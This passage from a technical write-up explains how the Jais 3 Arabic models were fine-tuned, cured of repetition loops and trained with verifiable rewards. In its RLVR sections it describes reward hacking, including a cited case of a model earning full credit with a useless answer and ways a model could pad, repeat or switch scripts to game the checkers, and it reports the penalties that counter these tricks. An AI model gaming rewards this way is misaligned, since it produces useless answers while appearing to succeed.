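| 32B | NVIDIA H200 | No record | 1.33 | 0.98 |
| 36B | NVIDIA H200 | 10,900 GPU hours | 1.35 | 0.99 |
| 375B | NVIDIA H200 | 76,900 GPU hours | 1.21 | 0.88 |

The 0.9B model's total loss, its loss per token multiplied by the number of tokens, is about 14% higher than the 3.7B model's on the same text. Its loss per token is lower because its tokenizer cuts the text into smaller pieces, which are easier to predict. During training, the 0.9B model's loss per token fell from 2.81 to about 1.74 within 500 updates and then declined slowly, with no sudden jumps.

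These losses don't measure how much Arabic the models learned or how much English they kept; only tests before and after the adaptation can show that. The drop during the cooldown is partly due to easier text. When the 0.9B model switched to the cooldown data, its loss was already down to 1.44. Replay also lowers the training loss, because the model has seen similar text before. In *Fisher-Guided Submodular Data Selection for Continual Pre-Training of Large Language Models* (2026), which adapted models to medicine, the run with 50% replay had the lowest training loss, about 1.47, compared with 2.10 without replay, but models trained with more replay learned less about medicine.

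CS-2 hours and GPU hours are not directly comparable, because a CS-2 is a whole computer and a GPU is a single processor. Among the NVIDIA runs, the 375B model took seven times as many GPU hours as the 36B, although it uses only five times as many parameters per token. Its 76,900 GPU hours would take a little over three days on 1,000 H200s. At the same speed, the 15.1 trillion tokens of its original pretraining would take about 5.8 million GPU hours, or 75 times as many.

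## Fine-tuning on conversations, and the removal of repetition loops

After the cooldown, the Jais Team trained each model on examples of the behaviour it wanted from an assistant. This supervised fine-tuning (SFT) used 22.2 million examples totalling 40.8 billion tokens, about a fifth as much text as the main stage of continual pretraining. The penalty was again −log *p*, but it applied only to the assistant's side of each conversation, including the commands sent to software tools. The model read the user's questions and the tools' output without having to predict them.

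*Jais 3* groups the data into six categories. The token counts below are for the two largest models, which were trained on slightly more than one full pass over the data, but each category's share is the same for all six models.

| Category | Tokens | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Arabic instructions, culture and safety | 10.3 billion | 25.1% |
| Replay of K2 Horizon's earlier training data | 10.3 billion | 25.0% |
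| Questions about long documents | 7.1 billion | 17.3% |
| English chat, code, mathematics and science | 6.0 billion | 14.5% |
| Agent work and tool use, including Arabic office files | 5.8 billion | 14.2% |
| Translation and Arabizi | 1.6 billion | 3.9% |

These shares are a rough guide to how much each category influenced the models. The 425,000 agent records are 2% of the examples, but they average about 13,700 tokens each, compared with 1,800 for the whole mixture. The share for long documents probably overstates their influence, because most of those tokens are in the documents themselves, which don't count toward the training loss.

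The team packed the conversations into sequences of 131,072 tokens, 16 times as long as in continual pretraining, to keep long examples whole. The packing program never split a conversation, and the model's attention stopped at the boundaries between conversations. Each update covered 32 sequences, or 4.2 million tokens. Fine-tuning the 375B model took 45 hours on 1,024 H200 processors.

### Answering with or without written reasoning

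Fine-tuning taught the models to answer in two modes. In high-thinking mode, the model works through the problem in a written reasoning trace before giving its answer. In low-thinking mode, it answers directly, which is faster, uses less compute, and is usually enough for simple requests such as translating one sentence.

A marker at the start of the assistant's turn sets the mode. In high-thinking examples, the reasoning follows this opening marker, and a closing marker separates it from the answer. Low-thinking examples have an empty reasoning block. The software running the model supplies the opening marker, so the team didn't train the model to predict it. The team did train the model to predict the closing marker, so that it learns when to stop reasoning. Of the 31.4 million assistant turns in the mixture, 16.4 million are high-thinking and 15.0 million are low-thinking.

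K2 Horizon also has a medium setting. According to vLLM's *K2 Horizon 7B*, users can choose the setting for each request, and the default is high. The Jais Team used no medium examples in fine-tuning, so high or low is a better choice for running Jais 3.

Reasoning is useful as training material only if it leads to the answer that follows, so the team used a language model to compare the end of the trace with the answer in 10.4 million turns. The model flagged 2.5% of the turns as inconsistent. Two sets of Arabic and Arabizi instructions accounted for 87% of the flags, and the team removed the faulty rows. It did not filter the agent records for this problem, although they had about 14,000 flags.

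### Questions about 22 countries

One of the new datasets has 1.37 million questions and answers about the 22 member states of the Arab League. They cover politics, history, geography, food, folklore and local expressions. About 70% use the local dialect and the rest use MSA. The questions about Somalia, Djibouti and Comoros are all in MSA.

Gemma 4, an open-weight model from Google with 31 billion parameters, wrote the questions. Each prompt specified a country, a variety of Arabic, a subject, a difficulty, a type of asker and a form, such as a comparison or a request for an opinion. For example, a prompt might call for an easy factual question in Tunisian Arabic from a traveller about Tunisian food. Gemma then wrote a reasoning trace and an answer for each question.

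Gemma and Alibaba's Qwen3.6 each checked every answer against what they had learned in training, and the team rejected an answer if both flagged it. This rule probably let some mistakes through. Answers that only Gemma flagged were more likely to contain a real error, usually a wrong name, than those that only Qwen flagged.

Both models can also miss the same error, especially if the facts have changed recently. So the team checked answers on the most error-prone subjects against a fixed copy of Arabic Wikipedia. A search program found 150 passages for each question, and a ranking model selected the best seven. Qwen compared the answer with these passages. If the answer was not correct, Gemma rewrote it using only the passages, and Qwen checked the new version. The team searched the web when Wikipedia had no suitable evidence, and set aside answers that still lacked support.

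This procedure covered 220,511 examples, or 16% of the dataset. The other 84% depend on how much Gemma and Qwen's training data covered Arab countries, which may not be much for subjects such as village customs. Gemma also did the final check that each answer was natural Arabic in the requested variety. This check is a weak safeguard for dialect, given the drift towards MSA that Li described to The National.

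### Translation and conversion to Arabizi

Another dataset trains translation and transliteration, which are easy to confuse. Transliteration changes the script but keeps the language, so a model asked to put the Egyptian عايز إيه؟ into Arabizi should write something like "3ayez eh?", not "What do you want?"

Gemma generated all 812,160 examples. About three quarters are translations between English and MSA, classical Arabic or one of seven regional dialects. The rest convert text between Arabic script and Arabizi. The instructions allowed natural variation in Arabizi spelling.

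Automatic checks removed answers with obvious faults, such as repetition or text left untranslated. Gemma then judged the remaining answers without seeing the reasoning behind them. An answer had to score at least 4 out of 5 on every measure of quality, be in the right language variety and keep details such as names, numbers and negations. Of the translations, 94.3% passed both rounds, compared with 82.5% of the transliterations.

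For Palestinian, North Levantine and Yemeni Arabic, the team took dialect text from public research collections and had Gemma translate it into English. These examples should be more reliable than the dialect conversations in the pretraining data, where models wrote the dialect side. The Iraqi examples are weaker because the dialect text was itself machine-generated: the team translated English sentences into Iraqi and then back into English. Jon and colleagues found that even the best translation models did poorly in some dialects, including Iraqi.

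### Conversations that depend on an earlier turn

A user might mention a nut allergy, discuss travel plans for a while and then ask for a dessert recipe. If the assistant has lost track of the allergy, its answer can be fluent but dangerous. *MultiChallenge* (Sirdeshmukh, Deshpande and colleagues, 2025) tested four kinds of long conversation in which models often fail, and no leading model of the time reached 50%. The Jais Team built its fine-tuning conversations around the same four kinds, in which the assistant has to remember facts about the user, keep following an early instruction, work from the right version of an edited text, or stay consistent with its own earlier answers.

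One program planned each conversation, including where to put the crucial fact or instruction. Two others generated the user's and the assistant's turns, and the one generating the assistant's turns had no access to the plan. A check then confirmed that the crucial turn was present and unambiguous, that at least one exchange separated it from the final question, and that the final question did not repeat it. For some conversations, the check also confirmed that changing the crucial fact would change the correct answer. In the allergy example, replacing nuts with milk would require a different recipe.

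A model then answered the final question again without seeing the original answer. Gemma and Qwen both had to approve the conversation, since models from different developers are less likely to make the same mistake. The team used the same method to add reasoning. A model regenerated every assistant turn with a reasoning trace, and each new answer had to agree with the original because later turns depended on it.

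The result was 8,063 conversations with a planned dependency and 4,192 without one. Together they make up 0.19% of the fine-tuning tokens, which is small for a skill that users need in almost every long conversation.

### Questions about long Arabic documents

The long-document data includes about 111,000 multiple-choice questions on texts originally written in Arabic, such as laws, financial documents, classical works, news and fiction. The median text has about 43,000 tokens, or about 23,000 Arabic words. About a quarter of the questions require evidence from several parts of the text, and the rest require the model to find one or two relevant passages.

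The wrong options are deliberately tempting. One might be a sentence from the text that does not answer the question, and another might differ from the correct option by a single word. In a few questions, the correct choice is "the context does not determine the answer". The team kept a question only if a model independently reached the expected answer. It also rejected questions with options that could be ruled out by their length, and answers whose reasoning relied on such tricks. These checks address the fault the team left in the cooldown questions, where the longest option was too often correct.

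Keeping only the questions a model can solve removes faulty ones, but it also removes sound questions that are too hard for today's open models. The texts in the set are at most 128K tokens long, and the team dropped every fine-tuning example longer than 131,072 tokens. Beyond that length, five of the six models rely on what K2 Horizon learned earlier.

### Misspelled questions

Typing errors in Arabic often produce another real word. For example, in the question "What are the physical benefits of fasting?", the word for fasting is الصيام (*al-ṣiyām*). Changing its last letter gives الصياد (*al-ṣayyād*), "the hunter". An earlier Jais model answered the altered question by describing the benefits of hunting. Native speakers who tested that model found that it recovered the intended meaning of almost all other kinds of altered question.

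To correct this, native speakers wrote 1,392 prompts. Most contained misspellings, words run together, false premises, or dialect mixed into MSA. The rest posed moral or practical dilemmas. Gemma wrote five variants of each prompt and answered them. Three models from different developers then checked whether each answer addressed the intended question, and 5,131 examples remained. A manual check of 100 found 97 correct.

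When the assistant cannot tell which word a user intended, it should ask. For example, a user who asks about business in "Duba" may mean Dubai or the Saudi town of Duba. The team prepared 20,000 examples of this kind but did not use them, because the final model no longer had the weakness. The 5,131 examples it did use make up 0.007% of the tokens, so they can do little more than correct a specific behavior in a model that already handles most errors.

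### Why language models get stuck

Fine-tuning also worsened repetition loops, in which a model repeats the same words until it reaches its output limit without giving an answer. In agent work, one loop can hold up an entire task. The models already looped before fine-tuning, although the Jais Team presents looping as a fault that fine-tuning introduces. The team measured loops in an average of 8.2% of answers after the cooldown and 13.8% after fine-tuning.

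Loops are most common at low temperature. Temperature controls how strongly the program favours the most probable token. At temperature *T*, the program raises each token's probability to the power 1/*T* and rescales the results to add up to one. If two tokens have probabilities of 60% and 40%, these stay the same at a temperature of 1, but at 0.1 the first rises to 98%. The model then almost always makes the same choice when it reaches a similar point in the text.

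Pipis, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Wait, Wait, Wait... Why Do Reasoning Models Loop?*, tested several open reasoning models on problems from a school mathematics contest. A model with 1.5 billion parameters looped in 30% of its answers when it always chose the most probable token. The 32-billion-parameter model whose reasoning it was trained on looped in 4%.

They attribute the difference to what the smaller model fails to learn. Suppose that in the training examples the next step is useful 70% of the time and restates an earlier fact 30% of the time. If a small model has not learned which of five possible steps is useful, it spreads the 70% evenly and gives each step 14%. Restating the fact still has 30%, so it becomes the most probable choice, and the model returns to a fact it has already stated.

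Much of the new reasoning in Jais 3's fine-tuning data came from models with 27 or 31 billion parameters. The smaller Jais models, like that 1.5-billion-parameter model, were therefore learning from larger models' reasoning, which may explain why fine-tuning increased looping and why the smallest model looped most. However, Duan, Pang and colleagues (2026) found no significant link between size and looping across a varied collection of models in *Circular Reasoning*. The six Jais 3 models are a cleaner comparison because their training was nearly the same, and their results fit Pipis and colleagues' explanation better.

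In *Learning to Break the Loop*, Xu, Liu and colleagues (2022) found that the more often a sentence has appeared in the text, the more likely a language model is to write it again. A loop therefore gets stronger as it continues, and after several rounds even a higher temperature may not break it.

A repetition penalty, like the one in the recommended settings for Jais Speech, can reduce looping while the model is running. Liquid AI's *Reducing Doom Loops with Final Token Preference Optimization* warns that such a penalty does not fix the cause of the looping and can make answers worse. The penalty also applies to repetition that belongs in the text, such as a variable name in a program.

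### Finding the token where a loop starts

The Jais Team instead used final token preference optimization (FTPO), a short training stage that changes the model's choice of a single token. In *Antislop*, Paech, Roush and colleagues (2025) introduced the method to remove overused phrases. One target was the name Elara, which a Gemma model used in its stories about 85,000 times as often as people do. After the words "Once upon a time, Princess", they marked "Elara" as the rejected token and names such as "Nadia" and "Freya" as chosen ones. Liquid AI, a company that develops small language models, adapted the method to remove repetition loops.

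For Jais 3, each fine-tuned model answered prompts from a collection of 474,229, at temperatures from 0.1 to 0.4 so that loops would be frequent. A program searched the answers for text that occurred at least four times in a row and covered at least 60 characters. If a model wrote "Let me check the total again." over and over, the rejected token would be the "Let" that began the second copy. The chosen tokens would be up to 20 plausible alternatives from the model's own predictions at that point, perhaps "The" or "So".

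Words such as "Wait" start many loops, but they also introduce useful corrections. If most of the training examples rejected these words, the model might stop using them altogether. The team therefore selected examples less often when their rejected token was common. If a token occurred 100 times as often as the median, its examples had a selection weight of (1/100)^0.3, or about a quarter. The final set for each model had between 10,530 and 11,486 examples.

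### How the loss changes one choice

A language model first gives every possible token a raw score, called a logit, and then converts the scores into probabilities. FTPO works on the logits. For each chosen token, the margin Δ is its logit minus that of the rejected token. The team set a target margin of 2, at which the chosen token is *e*², or 7.4, times as probable as the rejected one. The preference loss is the average, over all chosen tokens, of

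*w* × log(1 + *e*^(2 − Δ)), where *w* = (2 − Δ)/2, limited to the range from 0 to 1.

| Margin Δ | Probability relative to the rejected token | Weight *w* | Log term | Contribution to the loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −0.5 | 0.6 times | 1 | 2.58 | 2.58 |
| 1 | 2.7 times | 0.5 | 1.31 | 0.66 |
| 2 | 7.4 times | 0 | 0.69 | 0 |

At a margin of −0.5, the formula for *w* gives 1.25, which the limit reduces to 1. The chosen token is still less probable than the rejected one, so training applies the full weight. At a margin of 1, the weight is 0.5. At a margin of 2, the weight is 0, so training stops widening the gap, although the log term is still positive and would otherwise keep widening it.

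A second term limits how far the other tokens' logits move. It penalises the square of each logit's change from its value before FTPO. The logits of the rejected and chosen tokens can move by 0.5 without penalty, and beyond that the penalty is light. If all of them moved by 1, the penalty would be 0.05 × (1 − 0.5)² = 0.0125. If the logits of all the other tokens in the vocabulary moved by 1, it would be 0.4 × 1² = 0.4, or 32 times as much. The term therefore leaves room to change the logit for "Let" while discouraging a general shift across the vocabulary.

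The team trained a LoRA adapter, a set of added parameters, and then merged it into the model. They stopped training once an average of 35% of the chosen tokens had become more probable than the rejected one. A threshold this low can be enough because, at low temperature, only one alternative has to become more probable than the rejected token for the model to continue differently. Liquid AI found that longer training tended to damage the model and often created new loops.

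FTPO seems to have done little harm to writing quality in its original use, which was removing unwanted phrases. In Paech and colleagues' tests on a 12-billion-parameter Gemma model, it removed 83–92% of these phrases and kept writing quality within 1% of the original. Direct preference optimization, a more common method, removed 80–82% and lowered quality by 6 to 15 points.

### Loop rates before and after

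The Jais Team tested every stage on 3,061 prompts that it had not used to find loops. Each model answered every prompt once at each of three temperatures (0.1, 0.3 and 0.6), in high-thinking mode, with up to 22,000 tokens per answer. That gives 9,183 answers for each model at each stage. The table shows the percentage that contained a loop.

| Model | After cooldown | After SFT | After FTPO | Final model |
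|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9B | 16.5% | 31.1% | 1.2% | 0.2% |
| 3.7B | 9.1% | 15.9% | 0.9% | 0.4% |
| 7B | 10.3% | 14.1% | 1.5% | 1.1% |
| 32B | 4.0% | 6.5% | 0.4% | 0.3% |
| 36B | 5.5% | 9.9% | 1.4% | 0.6% |
| 375B | 3.9% | 5.4% | 1.9% | 0.8% |
| Average | 8.2% | 13.8% | 1.2% | 0.6% |

FTPO cut the smallest model's loop rate from 31.1% to 1.2%, and the largest model's from 5.4% to 1.9%. Reinforcement learning, the last training stage, then lowered the rate for every model. FTPO reduced looping most at low temperature. Before FTPO, the 7B model looped in 18.8% of answers at a temperature of 0.1 and 7.7% at 0.6. Afterwards, its rate was between 1.1% and 1.9% at all three temperatures tested.

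The 375B model had the lowest rate before FTPO and the highest after it. Its adapter did not change the routed experts, which hold 97% of the model's parameters, and this may have limited the correction. The rate fell from 6.5% to 0.4% in the dense 32B model, where the adapter covered the attention and feed-forward parts of every layer.

FTPO may also need to be repeated after further training. The K2 Team had already used it on its small models, yet the 0.9B Jais model looped in 30.0% of answers at the end of the main stage of continual pretraining. A company that fine-tunes Jais 3 on its own documents should test for loops again.

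The team used the same program to find loops for training and to count them in the test. It detects only exact repetition, so it can miss a model that repeats itself in slightly different words. *When Can One Neuron Fix Repetition Loops in LLMs?* (2026) describes this problem in models with 26 and 31 billion parameters that had been treated for exact loops by a different method. On difficult factual questions, these models often kept correcting themselves until they reached the output limit, and one used thousands of tokens on the title of a single television episode. Counting the answers that reach the limit would catch such cases.

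Most of the test prompts come from English mathematics, programming and chat datasets, so the table does not directly measure how often Jais 3 loops in Arabic. The best evidence that FTPO reduced looping in Arabic is that it raised the 7B model's average on the Arabic tests by about two points. The training examples contained no new facts about Arabic, so the gain probably came from questions that the model had previously looped on instead of answering.

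## Reinforcement learning on tasks that can be checked by rule

The last training stage, reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), aimed to make the models' answers correct more often. RLVR makes higher-scoring answers more probable. It needs a way to check the result but, unlike fine-tuning, no example answer to copy.

*Tulu 3* (2024), a report on a family of open models, named the method reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR). Earlier reinforcement learning for chatbots usually relied on a reward model, a second network that learns to predict which answers people prefer. RLVR replaces the reward model with a program that checks answers. The program is consistent and takes little compute, but it rewards any answer that passes the check, even a useless one.

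### The five kinds of task

The Jais Team built the training set from tasks that a program can check. *Jais 3* counts 19,769 entries, all with Arabic prompts.

| Task | Entries | Main sources | Check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Instruction following | 7,818 | New Arabic constraints, two translated public sets | A small program for each constraint |
| Grammatical analysis | 4,833 | The Qur'an, classical texts, school exams | Comparison with a reference analysis |
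| Mathematics | 3,718 | Translated problem sets | Comparison with a reference answer |
| Vowel marks | 2,000 | Mostly classical texts | Comparison letter by letter |
| Code | 1,400 | Translated programming problems | Test cases |

Instruction following here means obeying constraints that a program can verify, such as using no commas or ending with a given word. The 7,818 entries contain only about 4,700 different prompts. Gemma translated 2,774 of the entries from English, which broke many of the checks. For example, a prompt might require an Arabic keyword while its checker still searched for the English one. The team kept only the prompts whose checks still worked or could be repaired.

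The other 5,044 entries use constraints specific to Arabic. One might require exactly three *hamza* signs, and another might require the dual form of a given noun, which Arabic uses for two of something. The checkers recognise such forms by looking them up in lists of 1,600 to 7,100 words for each type of constraint.

For vowel marks, the team used only sentences with every mark that grammar or word structure requires, apart from a few standard conventions. Two language models from different developers checked 88% of these items and 76% of the grammar items against their source passages. The team ran each reference answer through its scoring program and dropped the prompt if the answer scored below 0.99, since a program that gives correct answers low scores would produce misleading rewards in training.

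### Sixteen answers to the same prompt

Each model answers every prompt 16 times in high-thinking mode, at a temperature of 1 so that the answers differ. The program ignores the reasoning trace and scores only the answer. Training then compares each answer's reward *R*ᵢ with the average of its group:

*A*ᵢ = *R*ᵢ − (*R*₁ + *R*₂ + … + *R*₁₆) / 16.

The result, *A*ᵢ, is the answer's advantage. Suppose that 4 of the 16 answers to a mathematics problem are correct and earn 1, while the rest earn 0. The average is 0.25, so each correct answer has an advantage of +0.75 and each wrong one −0.25. Training raises the probability of every token in the correct answers and lowers it in the wrong ones. A correct answer has more influence when correct answers are rare. If only one of the 16 were correct, its advantage would be +0.94 and each wrong answer's would be −0.06.

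*DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced this comparison within a group. The usual earlier method also trained a second network to estimate the expected reward, which took far more computing resources.

If all 16 answers to a problem are correct, the average reward is 1 and every advantage is 1 − 1 = 0. Every advantage is also 0 if all 16 fail (0 − 0 = 0), so the model learns nothing from either kind of group. These groups become more common as a model improves. During RLVR, their share rose from 9–23% to 30–57% for every model except the 0.9B.

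*DAPO* (2025) proposed generating extra groups of answers and discarding those in which every answer received the same reward. The Jais Team did this for the 375B model. 80% of the mathematics groups had identical rewards, and the team had to generate 267 groups on average to get 128 usable ones. It also gave this model 10,900 additional instruction prompts, keeping only those on which an earlier version's rewards varied across eight answers.

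The original group method divides each advantage by the standard deviation of the group's rewards. The Jais Team left this step out, following *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training* (2025), because dividing by the standard deviation gives extra weight to problems that the model almost always or almost never solves. If 15 of 16 answers are correct, the standard deviation is 0.24, and dividing by it would change the wrong answer's advantage from −0.94 to −3.9.

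The same paper also criticises dividing an answer's influence by its length, but the Jais Team kept that step. It gives every answer the same total weight, so each token in a wrong answer of 10,000 tokens is corrected a tenth as strongly as in one of 1,000. This favours short answers when they are right and long ones when they are wrong.

In each round, the model wrote 16 answers to each of 128 prompts, 2,048 in all, and the team used them for four updates. The 200 rounds came to 800 updates. To keep a round from changing the model too much, training compares each token's current probability with its probability at the start of the round. If ρ is the ratio of the two, the objective for that token is

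min(ρ*A*, clip(ρ, 0.8, 1.2) × *A*),

where clip keeps ρ between 0.8 and 1.2. Once a token in a good answer is 20% more probable than it was, raising it further brings no benefit. *Tulu 3* also penalised a model for drifting away from its starting point over the whole run, but the Jais Team used no such penalty.

The two mixture-of-experts models needed one more correction. The software that generates answers and the software that trains the model compute slightly different probabilities for the same token, and the difference was largest in these models. The team weighted each token by the ratio of the two probabilities, capped at 2.

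### Rewards for following instructions

A correct mathematics answer earns 1, and so does a program that passes all its tests. Anything else earns 0, including a correct answer without the prescribed Arabic phrase that introduces the final result. Instructions allow partial credit. If *s* is the fraction of constraints that an answer meets, its reward is

*R* = *s* − 0.4*P*(repetition) − 0.3*P*(too short) − 0.1*P*(too long) − 0.2*P*(wrong script),

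where each penalty *P* lies between 0 and 1. Without the penalties, a model could meet "use this word three times" by writing the word three times and stopping. It could pad an answer with repeated sentences to reach a required length, or slip into English to avoid a difficult Arabic form.

The repetition penalty is based on how often the most common word occurs, how many phrases and sentences recur, and how far the text can be compressed. It does not count repetition the user asked for. The script penalty grows with the share of Latin letters in an Arabic answer, or Arabic letters in an English one, but does not apply to code.

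Suppose a user asks for a description of an Emirati dish with no commas and a particular last word, and the expected length is at least 60 words. A 30-word answer that meets both constraints has a shortness penalty of ((60 − 30)/60)² = 0.25, so its reward is 1 − 0.3 × 0.25 = 0.925. For a 15-word answer the formula gives 0.83, which is high for so little text. A separate rule therefore limits the reward to 0.2 when an answer meets every constraint but is shorter than about a third of the expected length.

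There are three other limits of this kind. An answer can earn at most 0 if much of its text is in the wrong script, at most −0.25 if the token limit cuts it off, and at most −0.5 if it is severely repetitive. So a model that gets stuck in a loop loses reward even if it has met every constraint, which may be why looping became even rarer during reinforcement learning.

Such safeguards matter because a model can satisfy a rule with a poor answer. In *Diagnosing and Correcting Reward Hacking in Verifiable Instruction Following*, Yoon, Seo and colleagues (2026) gave DeepSeek V4 Pro a request that required exactly five numbers in the answer. It replied "No. 0 1 2 3 4" and earned full marks for the constraint. Three language models judging the answer's quality gave it 2 out of 10, compared with 9.33 for the answer to the same request without the constraint.

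Yoon and colleagues also trained small models on one of the collections that the Jais Team translated, rewarding them only for meeting the constraints. Across five setups, the share of constraints met rose from 27.0% to 44.9%, but answer quality fell from 4.5 to 3.0 out of 10. They then added a bonus for answers that would also be likely replies to the request without the constraints. With the bonus, quality was 4.6, but the share of constraints met rose only to 34.6%.

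The Jais 3 rules would probably catch "No. 0 1 2 3 4" because it is so short, but they would miss a hundred fluent words on the wrong subject, since no rule checks whether the answer addresses the request. Training on constraints can also make ordinary conversation worse. In Pyatkin, Malik and colleagues' *Generalizing Verifiable Instruction Following* (2025), this training lowered a Tülu model's score on a general chat test from 33.5 to 21.3. They suggest combining it with rewards for other tasks, such as mathematics or chat. The Jais Team included mathematics and code but not chat, and there is no later training stage to repair such damage.

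### Rewards for vowel marks and grammar

In a vowel-marking task, the model gets an unmarked sentence and has to return it with its marks. The score is

*S* = 0.75 × (share of letters correct) + 0.20 × (share of words fully correct) + 0.05 × (share of word endings correct).

The sentence كتب عمر ("Omar wrote") has six letters, and with full marks it is كَتَبَ عُمَرُ (*kataba ʿumaru*). Suppose that the model returns كَتَبَ عُمَرَ (*kataba ʿumara*), which has the wrong case ending on the name and turns Omar into the object of the verb. Five of the six letters are correct, along with one of the two words and one of the two endings:

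*S* = 0.75 × 5/6 + 0.20 × 1/2 + 0.05 × 1/2 = 0.625 + 0.100 + 0.025 = 0.75.

Case endings have a separate term because they are hard and too few to affect the letter score much, but the term's weight is small. If the wrong mark had been on the first letter of the name instead, the score would have been 0.775, only slightly higher, even though the reader could still have told who did the writing.

Changing a letter lowers the score much more. If the model replaces عمر (Omar) with عمرو (Amr), a different name, it scores 0 for the whole sentence even if every mark is right. A sentence returned without any marks can earn at most 0.10. Departing from the required layout, for example by adding a comment, reduces the score by up to 2%.

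Grammatical analysis is harder to score because the answer is prose. The program searches the answer for the word's role and case, then measures how much the answer overlaps with the reference. The overlap *O* ranges from 0 to 1, rising with shared words and falling with missing or extra ones.

| Answer | Score |
|---|---|
| Same wording as the reference | 1 |
| Role and case agree | 0.60 + 0.15*M* + 0.15*O* + 0.05*T* |
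| Role agrees, case is wrong | 0.25 + 0.10*O* |
| Role is wrong | 0.10*O* |

*M* is 1 if the answer gives the right sign of the case, or if the reference gives none. *T* is 1 if the answer analyses the right word. In the earlier sentence "the boy saw the man", the reference for *al-rajula* ("the man") would be object, accusative, marked by the final *-a*. An answer with all three facts and an overlap of 0.8 scores 0.60 + 0.15 + 0.12 + 0.05 = 0.92. With the same overlap, an answer that labels *al-rajula* a nominative object scores 0.33, and one that labels it the subject scores 0.08.

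When a prompt asks about several words, the program leaves out *T* and averages the words' scores, counting a missing word as 0. A model could try to gain credit by naming several possible roles for a word, so the program caps answers that do this at 0.30. It caps answers that are stuffed with grammatical terms or written in another language at 0.20.

A correct analysis can score up to 0.95 in different words, but it earns the full score only if it uses the reference's wording. Training compares the 16 answers with one another, so even this small gap nudges the model towards the phrasing of the reference books.

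### What the models gained

The Jais Team compared each final model with its version from just before RLVR. Arabic instruction following improved in all six models, by 7.0 points on average and by 16.4 points in the 0.9B. Scores on Arabic linguistics (vowel marks and grammatical analysis, tested on separate material) rose by 5.4 to 9.1 points. The average for mathematics and code rose by 23.4 points in the 0.9B and 14.8 in the 3.7B, but by only 0.7 in the 375B, which already scored at least 94.6% on those tests. Each model improved on between 18 and 25 of the 28 Arabic scores.

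Training mainly made most of the models more reliable on problems they could already solve some of the time. The team followed each mathematics problem in the training set from the model's first attempt to its last, with 16 answers per attempt. The five models from 3.7B upwards ended up getting all 16 answers right on 48–70% of the problems they had at first solved in only some answers. They also learned to solve 14–25% of the problems on which every answer had failed at first, but could no longer solve 4–6% of those they had solved before. The 0.9B model learned to solve a larger share of the problems it had failed at first, 36%, but could no longer solve 11% of the others.

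As the models became more reliable, their answers became less varied. The geometric mean of the probabilities a model gave to the tokens it wrote rose from 36–61%, depending on the model, to 66–94%. A user who asks for several answers may therefore get more similar ones.

The 375B model improved most on AraIFBench, the Jais Team's own test of Arabic instruction following, which measures whether an answer meets the constraints, not how useful it is. The share of tasks in which the model met every constraint rose from 83.7% to 94–95%, mostly in the first 90 of the 200 rounds. On word-form constraints, such as giving the dual of a noun, which had been its weakest category, its score rose from 68.8% to 95–99%.

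These scores show how well the model learned the kinds of task it was trained on. The synthetic training prompts use the same checking programs and types of constraint as AraIFBench, and the extra prompts for the 375B model targeted the types it was weakest on. The team excluded the benchmark's prompts and close matches from the training data, but a model can still learn to satisfy a particular checker without becoming as good at following instructions in general.

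Pyatkin and colleagues trained an 8-billion-parameter Tülu model on constraints that included those of IFEval, an older and widely used test. The model then scored 92.2% on IFEval but 44.6% on 58 new types of constraint. The second score had risen from 25.5%, so some of the learning carried over. The other half of the Jais Team's instruction-following average is an Arabic version of IFEval, and the translated training data also includes constraints from IFEval. The average gain of 7.0 points is therefore probably larger than the gain on unfamiliar instructions.

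### Training skills together or one at a time

Every round of RLVR mixed all five tasks, with 43 prompts for instructions, 29 for grammar, 28 for mathematics and 14 each for code and vowel marks. Training one skill at a time instead lets developers adjust the settings for each skill, but later stages may undo what the model learned in earlier ones.

The Jais Team tried both on the 3.7B model. Both versions started from the same checkpoint, used the same prompts and had 800 updates. One trained on the mixture throughout. The other trained on one skill at a time: 67 rounds on instructions, 22 on vowel marks, 45 on grammar, 44 on mathematics and 22 on code. The amount of training in each skill matched to within about 1%, so the versions differed only in the order of training. The table shows scores in high-thinking mode, averaged over three evaluations.

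| Test | Before RLVR | Change, mixed | Change, in sequence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arabic IFEval (instructions) | 71.7 | +5.4 | +5.3 |
| Grammatical analysis | 64.6 | +10.2 | +9.9 |
| Passages with all vowel marks correct | 30.9 | +4.2 | +6.6 |
| GSM8K (school word problems) | 97.3 | −0.1 | −10.3 |
| MATH-500 (harder problems) | 93.3 | +4.5 | −6.1 |
| AIME 2025 (competition problems) | 58.9 | +25.4 | +6.7 |
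| MBPP (short programs) | 85.7 | +4.0 | −1.6 |

The two versions tied on grammatical analysis and on Arabic instructions. On vowel marks, the sequence got more passages entirely right, but the mixture got fewer marks wrong overall (7.2% versus 9.5%). Much of that difference may come from passages in which the model altered the text itself, because the test counts every mark in such a passage as wrong.

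The versions differed clearly in mathematics. The sequential version lost about 13 points on GSM8K in its first 30 rounds, while it was training only on instructions. The later mathematics stage recovered only 1.5 of those points but added 13 points on the much harder AIME 2025.

The sequential version probably did not forget how to do school arithmetic, since it improved at competition problems and lost only 2.6 points on GSM8K in low-thinking mode. It may have reasoned for too long, reasoned in Arabic about English problems, or given its answers in a form that the scoring program did not recognise. The Jais Team lists these possibilities but did not test them. Another possible cause is that RLVR shortened the model's reasoning. *Nemotron-Cascade 2* (Yang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) found that some RLVR has this effect and that it can hurt performance in mathematics.

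In one clear case, a later stage undid an earlier one. The vowel-mark error rate rose from 9.9% to 13.2% during the grammar stage, mainly because the model more often changed the text it was supposed to copy. The mathematics stage then unexpectedly lowered the rate to 8.5%.

Skills outside the training mix changed little in either version, though both refused fewer harmful requests in one category. The mixed version scored higher on 20 of 25 tests of these skills in high-thinking mode.

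Other developers have also had good results from mixing tasks. NVIDIA trained earlier models in separate stages, but *NVIDIA Nemotron 3* (2025) describes training on all tasks at once as more stable and less prone to reward hacking, in which a model earns reward without doing the intended task. *The MiniMax-M2 Series* (2026) reports that training on tasks in sequence weakened skills learned earlier. *Nemotron 3 Super* (2026) also mixes most tasks, but trains on long software projects in a separate stage because the model's attempts at them take so long to generate.

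Training in sequence can still work well. Like the Jais Team, Yang and colleagues began with instruction following, and their 30-billion-parameter model reached gold-medal level at the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad. They put it first because it can harm general chat, and a later stage based on human preferences could repair that harm. They also added a stage in which the model learned from its own earlier checkpoints, using the best one for each group of skills. For mathematics, that was the checkpoint from before any reinforcement learning. The Jais Team's sequence had no such repair stage.

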